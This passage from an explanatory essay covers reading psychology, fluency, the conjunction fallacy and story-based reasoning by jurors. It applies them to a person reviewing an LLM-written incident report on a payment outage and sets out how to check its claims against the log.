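
The result is also a correlation, so it doesn't show what caused what. Absorption may stop readers from noticing false notes, or noticing a false note may break their absorption. Some students may also have been bored or suspicious from the start, which would make them less absorbed and quicker to find fault. Green and Brock randomly assigned students to different reading instructions, such as imagining themselves as a character or looking for words too hard for a fourth-grader (about nine years old). But the instructions did not reliably change how absorbed the students were and had no detectable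 effect on the number of circles.

Instructions worked better in their fourth experiment, which used a less gripping story about a boy and a dog stranded on an ice floe. The 87 students who looked for difficult words scored 58.97 for absorption, on a scale from 15 to 105, while the 79 who read normally scored 63.81. The first group also agreed slightly less with beliefs that the story implied, such as the value of loyalty (4.65 against 4.86 out of 7). This is evidence that absorption affects beliefs, but Green and Brock reported no count of false notes for this experiment, so it does not show that less absorbed readers find more errors.

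Later evidence for the link with fault-finding is weak. In an experiment with 160 people, published in 2011, Green and Donahue found a correlation of −0.16 between absorption and the number of false notes, so absorption accounted for less than 3% of the variation. They also told some readers afterwards that the story was inaccurate, either by accident or because the author had lied. Readers thought less of an author who had lied, but they kept the attitudes the story had given them.

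Absorption is unlikely to explain why somebody approves a false payments report, because few people become absorbed in a list of server events. It is a more plausible explanation when an editor misses a false detail in a memoir or a magazine feature.

### When smooth prose is a fair sign of truth

It can be reasonable to trust a statement because it is familiar or easy to read. There are many ways to get a fact wrong and usually only one way to get it right, so if most people try to report accurately, a person will hear the true version more often than any particular false one. People also tend to write more clearly about things they understand.

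Suppose an engineer who was on duty during the failure writes 100 sentences about it, and 80 are true. The engineer writes smoothly when sure of the facts and tends to be vague when guessing, so 56 of the true sentences read smoothly but only 7 of the false ones do. That means 56 of the 63 smooth sentences (89%) are true, compared with 24 of the 37 clumsy ones (65%). A reviewer with limited time would be right to start with the clumsy sentences.

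Now suppose an LLM writes 100 sentences, of which 80 are again true, and 95% of both the true and the false sentences read smoothly. That makes 76 smooth true sentences and 19 smooth false ones. Since 80% of the smooth sentences are true, the same share as in the whole text, smoothness no longer helps the reviewer tell true sentences from false ones.

Familiarity may still be some evidence that a claim about a public fact, such as the capital of Chile, is true, because true statements about such facts are common in the text that an LLM learns from. The contents of the shop's log are not public, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them. If the same LLM also writes the timeline and the email to customers, the reviewer may read the minutes-after claim three times without getting new evidence for it.

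Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught people to associate high fluency with false statements. This was harder when the fluency came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. But if nearly all the sentences in an LLM report are fluent, distrusting fluency would help a reviewer no more than trusting it, and the reviewer would need another way to decide what to check.

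### What to mark and how to read

One way is to mark every statement of certain types, whether or not it seems odd. In the payments report, the reviewer could mark every time, name and number, and every word that claims an order or a cause, such as "after" and "caused". Next to each mark, the reviewer writes what would have to be true, such as "no errors before 14:00" for the minutes-after claim. The reviewer should start with the claims that the diagnosis depends on. This routine is inferred from the experiments on reading, which did not test it. It would prevent a sentence from escaping attention just because it reads well.

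The Moses experiments show that a general warning that the text may contain errors is not enough. It is more promising to ask reviewers to judge whether each statement is true the first time they read it. *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true* (Warren, 2019) describes research in which people who behaved like fact-checkers in this way were less susceptible to the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues found that the instructions at first exposure help to explain why this effect varies between studies. However, the method relies on the reader's own knowledge, so it can't help a reviewer who has never seen the log.

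For the same reason, it may help to read the log before the report and write down the main times. The students who read about gliders and helicopters did much better when they had the relevant fact in front of them. Their task was easier than a real review because somebody had already picked out that fact for them.

It is less clear that a reviewer should make the text harder to read. Song and Schwarz gave 32 students the Moses question in either a plain black font or a grey, handwriting-like one. 88% answered "two" in the plain font, but only 53% did in the difficult one. The students also answered an ordinary question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives. The difficult font lowered correct answers to that question from 88% to 53%, as more students named another country or said they didn't know. None of them called the ordinary question distorted, so the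 font did not cause false alarms in the strict sense, but it did make people doubt correct answers.

The groups were also tiny, and the gap on the Moses question was about five people. In a second experiment, 60 students were given a question about Joshua and the whale (it should have been Jonah). The share who fell for it dropped from 47% to 23% in the difficult font. Correct answers to the ordinary question also fell, from 63% to 50%, but that drop was small enough to be chance.

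The best-known evidence that difficult fonts help people avoid mistakes comes from Alter and colleagues, who reported in 2007 that people did better on short mathematical puzzles with a tempting wrong answer when the print was hard to read. They argued that the difficulty made people think more carefully. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the number of correct answers. This removes much of the reason to expect Song and Schwarz's result to hold up, though it does not refute it directly, because solving puzzles is a different task from spotting a wrong name. Meyer and colleagues did find that difficult fonts slowed people down slightly, so, like the readers of Fazio and Marsh's slowed stories, people took longer without making fewer mistakes.

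## Estimating how likely a detailed account is

Each detail in an account is one more thing that could be false, so adding details can't make the whole account more likely to be true. But it can make the account seem more likely, especially if the new detail supplies a cause. A reviewer who finds nothing odd in the payments report may therefore overestimate the chance that it is right.

### The conjunction rule

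Take any two claims, A and B. If A is true, then B is either true as well or false. These two cases can't both happen, so their probabilities add up to the probability of A:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

P(A and B) can't be greater than P(A), because no probability is below zero. This is the conjunction rule, and it holds whether or not A and B are related.

Suppose card payments fail at the shop on 2% of days. Engineers install a faulty update on 0.5% of days, and a faulty update stops payments 80% of the time. The chance that a faulty update stops payments on a given day is 0.5% × 80% = 0.4%, a fifth of the chance that payments fail for any reason. But a reader who hears about a faulty update and a failure may think of the 80% chance that a faulty update causes a failure, and so judge the story with a cause to be more likely than a failure with no explanation.

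Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when somebody rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. LLMs can commit it too.

### Linda, the physicians and the forecasters

In the best-known example, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described an invented woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

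Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the rule once both statements were in front of them, so they tried to make it easier to see:

| How they put the question | People | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| The same, but "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
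| Choose a statement to bet on, for a possible $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Almost everybody followed the rule when told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman. So people made the error because feminism suited the description, not because they misunderstood the word "and".

Another bet was worded without "and" or "probable". A die had four green faces and two red ones, and students chose a sequence that would win them $25 if it came up during 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so whenever it came up, the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because it had a more typical share of greens.

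Medical expertise did not prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital physicians cases such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, a condition in which shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very unusual. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked a pair of symptoms like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

The forecasting questions are closer to the payments report because they add a cause. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended. The average estimate was 0.14%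 for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked four possible findings by likelihood. Only 23% ranked the finding that he had killed an employee above the finding that he was a drug addict. For another group, the first finding was that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. Tversky and Kahneman report that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely on its own and would not have occurred to the reader. They add that a lawyer who fills in unknown facts with guesses may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although each guess can only lower the probability that the whole account is true.

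### Why people make the error

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is representativeness, meaning how well something matches a mental picture. A feminist bank teller resembles the description of Linda more than a bank teller does, and people let the resemblance guide their estimate. For events with causes, such as the invasion, Tversky and Kahneman propose that the strength of the causal link guides people's estimates in the same way.

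Some critics say people are answering a different question. Katya Tentori's review *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* discusses three possible misreadings. People might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist when the other option says she is. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary speech. The word "and" does not always mean that both things are true of the same person, since "friends and colleagues" usually includes friends who are not colleagues.

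Researchers have tested all three. They added "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, asked people to bet real money, and told people that both events had to happen for a bet to pay. Error rates were lower than in the original experiments, but Tentori reports that the fallacy remained common. The forecasting experiment also avoids the first misreading. As Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in the blog post *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension but no invasion".

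Tentori's own explanation is confirmation, which is how far evidence raises the probability of a claim. Evidence *e* confirms a claim *h* if P(*h* given *e*) is greater than P(*h*). A claim can be very probable without any confirmation. In one experiment by Tentori and colleagues, people read that O. has a degree in violin performance. They then chose the most probable of three statements:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
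- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most people agreed that O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons. But O.'s violin degree makes the music lessons more likely and is irrelevant to the umbrella. Of the people who committed the fallacy, 83% chose the music lessons and 17% the umbrella. This is hard to explain if people commit the fallacy simply because the added detail is likely to be true.

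In *The conjunction fallacy*, Chung, Dorst, Mandelkern and colleagues (2025) point out that the music lessons are also relevant to the conversation, while the umbrella is not. In two experiments, they made the added detail relevant without changing its probability or its confirmation, and more people committed the fallacy. Relevance therefore seems to matter in its own right, though confirmation may still matter too.

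Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, asked 80 people to judge five scenarios and rate how strongly the evidence supported each added detail. They found no significant link between the strength of the support and the fallacy. However, they chose only details with some support, so they did not test whether a supported detail misleads people more than an unsupported one like the umbrella.

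Jönsson and Shogenji, in *A unified account of the conjunction fallacy by coherence*, argue that coherence explains the fallacy both in cases like Linda's and in cases where one event makes another more likely. They describe Tentori's theory as strained, complex and untestable in its present form. *Coherence and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2025) also examines the idea that coherence affects how often people commit the fallacy, using tasks where they read about one event and then rate others.

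Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, think that people reason correctly but with a noisy memory. In their model, a person estimates the probability of A by recalling a sample of past events and counting those that were A. The person misclassifies each event with a small probability *d*. The count therefore includes a share (1 − *d*) of the events that were A and a share *d* of those that were not, which gives an average estimate of

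(1 − 2*d*)P(A) + *d*

The noise pushes estimates of rare events upwards. Classifying an event as "A and B" takes two decisions, so Costello and Watts assume a higher error rate for combinations. Suppose that 5% of women like Linda are bank tellers and 4% are feminist bank tellers. With an error rate of 0.05 for single events and 0.09 for combinations, the values that best fitted one set of experiments, the average estimates are

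bank teller: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 9.5%

feminist bank teller: 0.82 × 0.04 + 0.09 = 12.3%

People who reason this way would usually rate the feminist bank teller as more probable, without comparing Linda with any stereotype.

Costello and Watts simulated a study with ten scenarios and obtained error rates that correlated closely with the real ones (0.95, where 1 is perfect). This overstates the simulation's accuracy, because it used the observed error rates to help set the probability of each combination. It also underestimated errors at the top of the range, producing a rate of 66% for the item that 84% of real people got wrong.

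If people are swayed by representativeness, confirmation or coherence, the minutes-after claim makes the payments report seem more probable to a reviewer because it fits the diagnosis. But if noise is responsible, a detail can make a report seem more probable without fitting anything in it.

The evidence on this point is mixed. Costello and Watts cite experiments from 1991 in which people made the error just as often when the two claims were about different people, such as Linda's feminism and a man's taste for jazz. But Tversky and Kahneman found that 58% of students thought a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, the error rate fell to 29%. The noise model can explain this drop. Heart attacks are more common among older men, so the probability of a heart attack and an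 age over 55 is closer to the probability of a heart attack alone when both are about the same man, and noise can more easily reverse the order.

### How well the findings have held up

In 2001, Kahneman and one of his main critics, Ralph Hertwig, ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). Each person read about Linda and estimated how many out of 100 people like her fitted one description. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". Because "and" can join two separate groups, as in "friends and colleagues", they gave another group the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to rule out that reading, and the average was 19.6.

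The same people read about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. They estimated that 18.4 out of 100 people like him were Republicans, and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists. The second estimate was slightly lower, as the conjunction rule requires. So adding a detail that suits a description does not always make the combination seem more likely, and a study that used only Linda would make the effect look stronger than it is.

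In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) asked 361 students the simple Linda question. Some students worked alone, while others could discuss it with one or two others before answering individually.

| | No payment for a correct answer | $4 for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% wrong | 33% wrong |
| In pairs | 48% wrong | 13% wrong |
| In threes | 26% wrong | 10% wrong |

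Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is not a serious concern for economics. But they told only the students who could earn the $4 that there was a correct answer, so the payment may not fully explain those students' lower error rate. Discussion also helped less than it could have. If each student had an independent 58% chance of getting the question wrong, and anyone who got it right could convince the others, only 34% of pairs and 20% of groups of three would have got it wrong. Deleting the word "single" from the description of Linda also lowered the error rate, to 36% for unpaid students working alone.

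People can overvalue a combination of events even when money is at stake. Miao's *Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy* reports an experiment in which people valued lottery tickets on a combination of a US election result and an economic outcome more highly than tickets on a single outcome. The difference was larger when the combination suited their politics, as a Harris victory and a stronger economy did for Democrats. Miao thinks preferences explain this better than beliefs do, so people may like such a ticket without thinking it is more likely to win.

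Recent error rates are lower than the original ones. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, asked 82 psychology students to rate the probability of each statement from 0 to 100. For Linda, 37% made the error, and between 22% and 34% did so for two other characters. According to Tentori's review, a suitable, carefully worded scenario can easily mislead more than half of people, but these figures suggest that a majority is far from guaranteed.

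The same students did worse on a question with no story. A single player had to draw a green poker chip from a bag in which 25% of the chips were green. In a team of two, both players had to draw green, one from a bag with 25% green chips and the other from a bag with 75%. The team's chance was 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, yet 60% of the students rated the team as more likely to win. When all three bags had 25% green chips, only 30% made the error. The bag with 75% green chips seems to have made the team look strong, although needing a second green chip could only lower the team's chance.

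In another study by Marshall and Meins, thinking aloud reduced adults' errors on probability questions about people but not on those about poker chips. Explaining their reasoning may help people notice that they are relying on a stereotype, but it doesn't help them realize that they need to multiply probabilities.

### Judging one account at a time

A reviewer usually has one report and must decide whether to believe it, and rarely gets to compare the whole report with just one of its claims. Nobody at the shop would ask whether "the update caused the failure" is more likely than "the update caused the failure and errors began minutes later".

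This makes some of the remedies less promising. The payments and discussions in the experiment by Charness and colleagues helped people who had both statements in front of them and only had to notice that one included the other. When Tversky and Kahneman gave the statements to separate groups, nobody could compare the two and apply the rule, and even doctoral students in decision science ranked the feminist bank teller too high.

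Asking for counts has the same limitation. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the combination. The share fell to 25% when the question asked how many out of 100 men. But each student estimated both numbers, and thinking of 100 individual men probably made it obvious that one group was part of the other. Chandrashekar and colleagues also asked for counts out of 100 but showed each person only one description of Linda, and the error persisted.

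It is also harder to say that someone who judges a single account has made a mistake, because the conjunction rule compares two probabilities given the same information. Reading about an invasion of Poland may remind a forecaster of a danger that the other group didn't consider. The forecaster would then be right to raise their estimate of a suspension, with or without an invasion. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) argues that such learning can account for much of what looks like faulty reasoning. The group that read only about a suspension may have given estimates that were too low, rather than the other group giving estimates that were too high.

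An exact time in an engineer's report also suggests that the engineer looked at the log, so a reviewer can reasonably trust the diagnosis more. This is consistent with the conjunction rule, because the added trust comes from learning something new about the engineer. As with Bob's alibi, the detail counts for much less if the author could easily have made it up, as an AI system could.

These experiments measured how probable people thought an account was, not how many false claims they flagged. A reviewer who finds a detailed report too convincing has less reason to open the log, but the experiments do not show how often reviewers miss a false claim as a result.

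### Multiplying the links

A reviewer can avoid a single overall impression by splitting the account into the links that it needs and estimating each one. The probability that all the links are true is the product of their conditional probabilities, which means that the estimate for each link assumes that the earlier ones are true:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

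For the diagnosis in the payments report, a reviewer who has not yet opened the log might write down these figures:

| Link | Probability if the earlier links are true | Probability of all links so far |
|---|---|---|
| The update reached the machines that handle card payments | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| The errors began after that | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| The update contained a fault that could stop payments | 0.8 | 0.58 |
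| That fault caused these errors | 0.9 | 0.52 |

The diagnosis has only about a 52% chance of being right, even though every link seems likely to be true and their average probability is 0.85. The reviewer should not approve the report, because a 52% chance is too low.

The reviewer has to estimate each link's probability assuming that the earlier links are true. A reviewer who knows nothing else about the update might put the chance that an unspecified fault caused these errors at only 0.3. Using that figure for the last link would give 0.17 for the whole account, which is far too low because it ignores the support from the earlier links.

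The result is only as accurate as the estimates. If the chance that the errors began after the update was 0.4 and not 0.8, the answer halves to 0.26. Small errors in the same direction also add up. If every estimate were 0.1 too high, the correct answer would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.31. A reviewer reassured by how well an account fits together will probably overrate the links that suit the story, so multiplication alone does not remove the problem.

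The list helps the reviewer choose the most useful check, which here is to look in the log for when the errors began. If they had begun after 14:00, the probability of that link would rise to 1 and that of the diagnosis to 0.65. Since the first error came at 13:20, both fall to 0, whatever the other three estimates are.

Some evidence supports estimating the parts separately. In the survey question about heart attacks, the error rate dropped from 65% to 31% when Tversky and Kahneman first asked students what percentage of the men were over 55. It dropped to 11% when they also asked for counts. Tversky and Kahneman say that breaking a judgment into parts gives some protection, but that people still get many of the numbers from intuition. The poker chip question shows that people can have every number they need and still go wrong, so the reviewer should actually do the multiplication. None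 of these experiments tested the method on a whole report.

The method can also underestimate how likely a long account is. Someone who splits a report into ten statements and gives each a cautious 0.9 will get 0.35, even if most of the statements follow almost automatically from the others. A statement that is nearly certain if the earlier ones are true should get 0.99 or 1. A detail that the diagnosis does not need, such as the name of the engineer who removed the update, should be left out of the product.

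A reviewer can also go wrong by listing too few alternatives. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by stories favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. If the update has a 52% chance of being the cause, the other causes together are almost as likely, at 48%, even though none looks like a serious rival on its own. They might be a fault at the card company (13%), a full database disk (11%), an expired security certificate (9%), a rush of customers (5%) and everything else (10%).

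If the reviewer assumes that the cause must be the update, the card company or the disk, the update's share becomes 0.52 ÷ (0.52 + 0.13 + 0.11), or 68%. The update seems more likely only because other explanations are missing, since the reviewer has learned nothing new about it. Including a line for causes nobody has thought of makes this mistake less likely, though the reviewer has to guess its probability.

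## Reaching a verdict from many pieces of evidence

Jurors, whom psychologists have studied closely, usually turn the evidence into a story and choose the verdict that fits the story. As they start to favour a verdict, they also rate the evidence for it more highly. Few people multiply probabilities when they have a lot of evidence to weigh, and a reviewer who judges as jurors do may think an account is well supported when its parts only support each other.

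### How jurors build a story

The evidence in a trial arrives in a jumble. Each witness knows only part of what happened, some witnesses contradict others, and often nobody saw the crucial moment. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, propose that jurors cope with this in three stages:

1. They build a story from the evidence and fill the gaps with what they know about similar events and about how people behave.
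2. They learn what each possible verdict requires, mainly from the judge's instructions. A verdict of self-defence, for example, may require that the defendant could not escape.
3. They look for the verdict that best matches the story. A juror might have to decide whether a man "pinned against a wall" was unable to escape.

The story model's main claim is that jurors base their verdict on the story they construct, not directly on the evidence. An event that a juror imagined to fill a gap can therefore influence the verdict along with the testimony.

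According to Hastie and Pennington's *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, jurors accept the story that does best on coverage and coherence. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. Coherence combines consistency, plausibility and completeness. To be consistent, a story must agree with the evidence the juror believes as well as with itself. Jurors' confidence in the story also depends on uniqueness, meaning that no other coherent story explains the evidence.

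The payments report seems to pass all of these tests if a reviewer reads nothing else. It accounts for all the evidence it mentions, its parts fit together, and it offers only one explanation. A reviewer can discover its poor coverage only by reading the log, which contains an error at 13:20 that the diagnosis can't explain. To test its uniqueness, somebody has to try to build a second story.

Plausibility depends on the reader as well as the story. After a jury acquitted the former American football star O. J. Simpson of two murders in 1995, black and white Americans reacted very differently. Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, speculates that more African Americans found it plausible that a racist detective had planted evidence, because they knew of many more cases of police misconduct. Similarly, an engineer who has seen full disks stop payments several times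 may question a diagnosis that a colleague accepts at once.

### Memory and the order of evidence

Pennington and Hastie tested the model with evidence from a real trial, in which a man called Johnson had killed another, Caldwell. The prosecution said it was murder, and the defence said it was self-defence.

OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011) summarises an experiment in which people read 119 statements from the trial, gave a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test. Those who chose "guilty" recognised more statements from the prosecution's story than those who chose "not guilty". They also "remembered" more statements that followed from that story but had never been in evidence. People who chose "not guilty" made the corresponding mistakes with the defence's story.

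Since correct and false recognitions rose together, people may have guessed that a statement had been in evidence if it fit their story. A reviewer who has accepted the payments report could likewise wrongly recall that the log showed no errors before 14:00.

The memory test does not show that the story caused the verdict. As Pennington and Hastie point out, people could have chosen a verdict for some other reason and then made up a story to justify it. So they ran another experiment in which they changed how easy it was to build each side's story. They played 130 students a recording of 100 sentences of evidence, 50 from each side, with the prosecution always first. Each side's sentences came either in the order in which the events happened (story order) or in the order in which witnesses had described them at the trial (witness order). The table shows how many students chose "guilty":

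| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All the students heard the same 100 sentences, but the guilty rate ranged from 31% to 78%. On average, story order gained the prosecution about 21 percentage points and the defence about 25. This is good evidence that people find a case more convincing when they can easily turn it into a story. Pennington and Hastie did not plant any false statements, so their results do not show how many the students would have caught.

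One result fits the model less well. If uniqueness matters, students should have been less confident when both sides had a clear story, but they were more confident than the other students. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this. Perhaps easy-to-follow evidence makes people more confident in whatever they decide.

A reviewer who compares the payments report with the log is in much the same position as a student who heard one side in story order and the other in witness order. The report presents the events as a story, while the log mixes the few relevant entries with thousands of irrelevant ones. Reports also tend to put the diagnosis at the top, which could influence the reviewer too. Hastie describes an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted after an opening statement that told the prosecution's story, and 40% after one that told the defence's.

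Hastie and Pennington acknowledge that most of their research concerned criminal trials, that none of it covered cases that provoke strong emotion or prejudice, and that a few mock jurors did not go through all the stages. They also watched four judges work through two of the cases. The judges seemed to build stories too, but spent much more time than jurors considering whether the witnesses were credible and how well the evidence supported each conclusion. Four judges are too few to show that legal training causes the difference.

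The effect of the order of evidence may also change when jurors discuss a case. Reardon (2008), in *Jury decision making and the Story Model*, had students and members of the public watch a trial on video and then deliberate. Some groups began with the evidence and others with the verdict. In groups that began with the verdict, students formed more consistent stories for the prosecution if the prosecution's case came in story order, while members of the public did so if the defence's case did. Both patterns reversed in groups that began with the evidence. The Story Model gives no obvious reason to expect these results.

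### One judgment at the end or one after each item

Other psychologists describe a verdict as the result of a calculation. In an averaging model, a juror has a rating of how likely guilt is and moves it part of the way towards each new item of evidence:

new rating = old rating + *w* × (value of the item − old rating)

Suppose *w* is 0.3 and a juror starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. An item with a value of 90 raises the rating to 62, and an item with a value of 10 then lowers it to 46.4. If the same items come in the opposite order, the rating ends at 53.6. The latest item has the most influence, which psychologists call a recency effect.

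In a Bayesian model, which follows the rules of probability, the juror multiplies the odds of guilt by the strength of each item of evidence. The order of the items does not matter as long as their strengths stay the same. According to Hastie, averaging models had described jurors better than Bayesian ones up to 1999. He thinks such formulas can usefully summarize how people judge, but they leave out how people picture and remember the events.

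People may combine evidence in different ways depending on when they have to give a judgment. In experiments from 1992, Pennington and Hastie found that people who gave a single judgment at the end of a case behaved as the story model predicts. When people gave a judgment after each block of evidence, an averaging model described their judgments better.

Qiao and Lagnado found a similar difference in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025). They gave 159 people a murder case with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some estimated the probability of guilt after every item. Their final estimates averaged 67% if the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% if the defence's did. The others gave an estimate only after each set of four, and the order made no reliable difference to their final estimates.

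In a second study, 93 people judged the first set of evidence item by item and the second set as a whole. Order again made no reliable difference. So the recency effect seems to occur only when people judge the later evidence one item at a time. But Qiao and Lagnado cite some earlier studies that found the effect even with a single judgment at the end. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes the research on evidence order as mixed, with most studies finding a recency effect.

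Qiao and Lagnado also asked people how likely each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and if not. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate from these answers what each person's estimate of guilt should have been. People who judged item by item came close to that estimate at every stage, but those who judged a whole set at once sometimes did not. When the defence's evidence came last in the first study, the people judging whole sets put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, although their answers implied 63%.

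The people who followed Bayes' rule most closely were also the ones affected by the order of the evidence. This is possible because the rule only covers how to combine the strengths people have assigned to each item. Someone can follow it exactly and still be swayed by the order if an item looks stronger or weaker depending on what came before. Answering so many questions about probability may also have made people reason more carefully than they would in a real trial.

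### How a leaning verdict changes the evidence

Both kinds of calculation start with the strength of each item and work towards a verdict. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, showed that the verdict can also affect how strong people judge each item to be. They gave students an invented court case in which a software company, Quest, sues an investor, Smith, for posting a damaging message about it on an internet bulletin board. Quest has since gone bankrupt. The two sides disagree on six points, such as whether the message or bad management ruined the company. They also disagree on whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

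The students first rated similar points about unrelated people and companies, on a scale from −5 to 5 on which higher numbers favoured Quest's side. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the points again. The main analysis covered 48 students, who split almost evenly:

| | Average rating before the case | Average rating after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 26 students who decided for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
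| 22 students who decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |

At first, both groups thought the internet was a little like a newspaper and a little like a telephone system. Afterwards, each group favoured the comparison that helped its side and rejected the other. Although the case was close enough to divide the students, 75% chose one of the top two levels of confidence in their verdict.

This pattern alone doesn't prove that the verdict changed the ratings, because students who happened to find Quest's arguments stronger in context would both rate them higher and decide for Quest. Holyoak and Simon addressed this in a later experiment by randomly varying one fact. Half of 64 students read that Smith had a history of harming and libelling companies, and the other half read that he had a history of constructive criticism. In the first group, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% in the second.

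Smith's history affected the ratings of other points too. Some of this influence is reasonable, because a man who has libelled companies before is more likely to have posted an unfounded message. But his character has little to do with whether the message or bad management ruined Quest, yet students who read about the bad Smith were more likely to blame the message. Their views on newspapers and telephones shifted in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance.

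Holyoak and Simon explain the shift with a network in which claims and verdicts strengthen or weaken each other. If a juror starts to favour Quest, every claim on Quest's side gets stronger and in turn adds support for Quest, while rival claims get weaker. The network settles when one verdict and its supporting claims are strong and the others are weak. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, calls this coherence-based reasoning and argues that it leads to systematic errors in trials.

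The shift begins before people commit to a verdict. In the first experiment, Holyoak and Simon told some students to wait for another judge's decision before giving theirs, and these students' ratings shifted while they waited. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, found shifts even when they asked students only to memorise or understand the case. A reviewer who reads the payments report "just to get the picture" may therefore already be changing how they will see the evidence.

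The effect is not universal. Six students in the first experiment changed their minds between their early leaning and their verdict, and Holyoak and Simon left them out of the main analysis. Three of the six gave final ratings that did not match their verdict. Still, coherence-based reasoning could explain how a reviewer misses a false claim even after opening the log. A reviewer who already believes that the update caused the failure may dismiss an error at 13:20 as a stray glitch, although the same error would have seemed important before they formed that belief.

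### When agreement is evidence

People can build coherent stories for opposite conclusions. *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* describes a computer model of two jurors who reached very different verdicts. Linking each juror's story to the testimony made both stories more coherent, even though the testimony was inconsistent. So a reviewer needs to know when an account's internal consistency is a reason to believe it.

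Suppose the odds that a claim is true are even, or 1 to 1. An engineer reports that it is true, and engineers are four times as likely to report this when it is true as when it is false (say 80% of the time against 20%). The report favours the claim 4 to 1. To update the odds, one multiplies them by the strength of each report. If a second engineer reports the same thing independently, the odds become

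1 × 4 × 4 = 16

or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. "Independently" means that, once we know whether the claim is true, one engineer's report tells us nothing more about what the other will report.

Now suppose that the second engineer just copies the first report. The copy would contain the claim whether or not it was true, so its strength is 1 to 1, and the odds are

1 × 4 × 1 = 4

or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The two reports agree perfectly, but the second adds nothing. Partial copying also does a lot of damage. If there is a 50% chance that the second engineer copied, agreement has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 when it is false. The second report is then worth only 1.5 to 1, which brings the odds to 6 to 1.

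The philosopher C. I. Lewis made the best-known case for treating agreement as evidence in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). He imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report might count for little alone, but together they can make the story very probable, because independent witnesses are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

For example, suppose the first error could have come at any of 51 times, all equally likely. Two engineers each name the right time half the time and otherwise pick a wrong one at random. If one of them says 13:20, there is a 50% chance that this is correct. If both say 13:20 independently, the chance is 98%, because two wrong guesses will seldom match.

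Agreement is much weaker evidence when a falsehood fits the story. Suppose engineers who don't know the time choose one that sounds right, so that half the wrong answers are 14:05, just after the update. If both engineers say 14:05, there is only a 7% chance that they are right, compared with 4% if only one says it. In practice, errors often do follow updates, so the chance would start higher, but the second engineer's agreement would still only double the odds. Agreement is strongest as evidence when it is about a detail nobody would have guessed.

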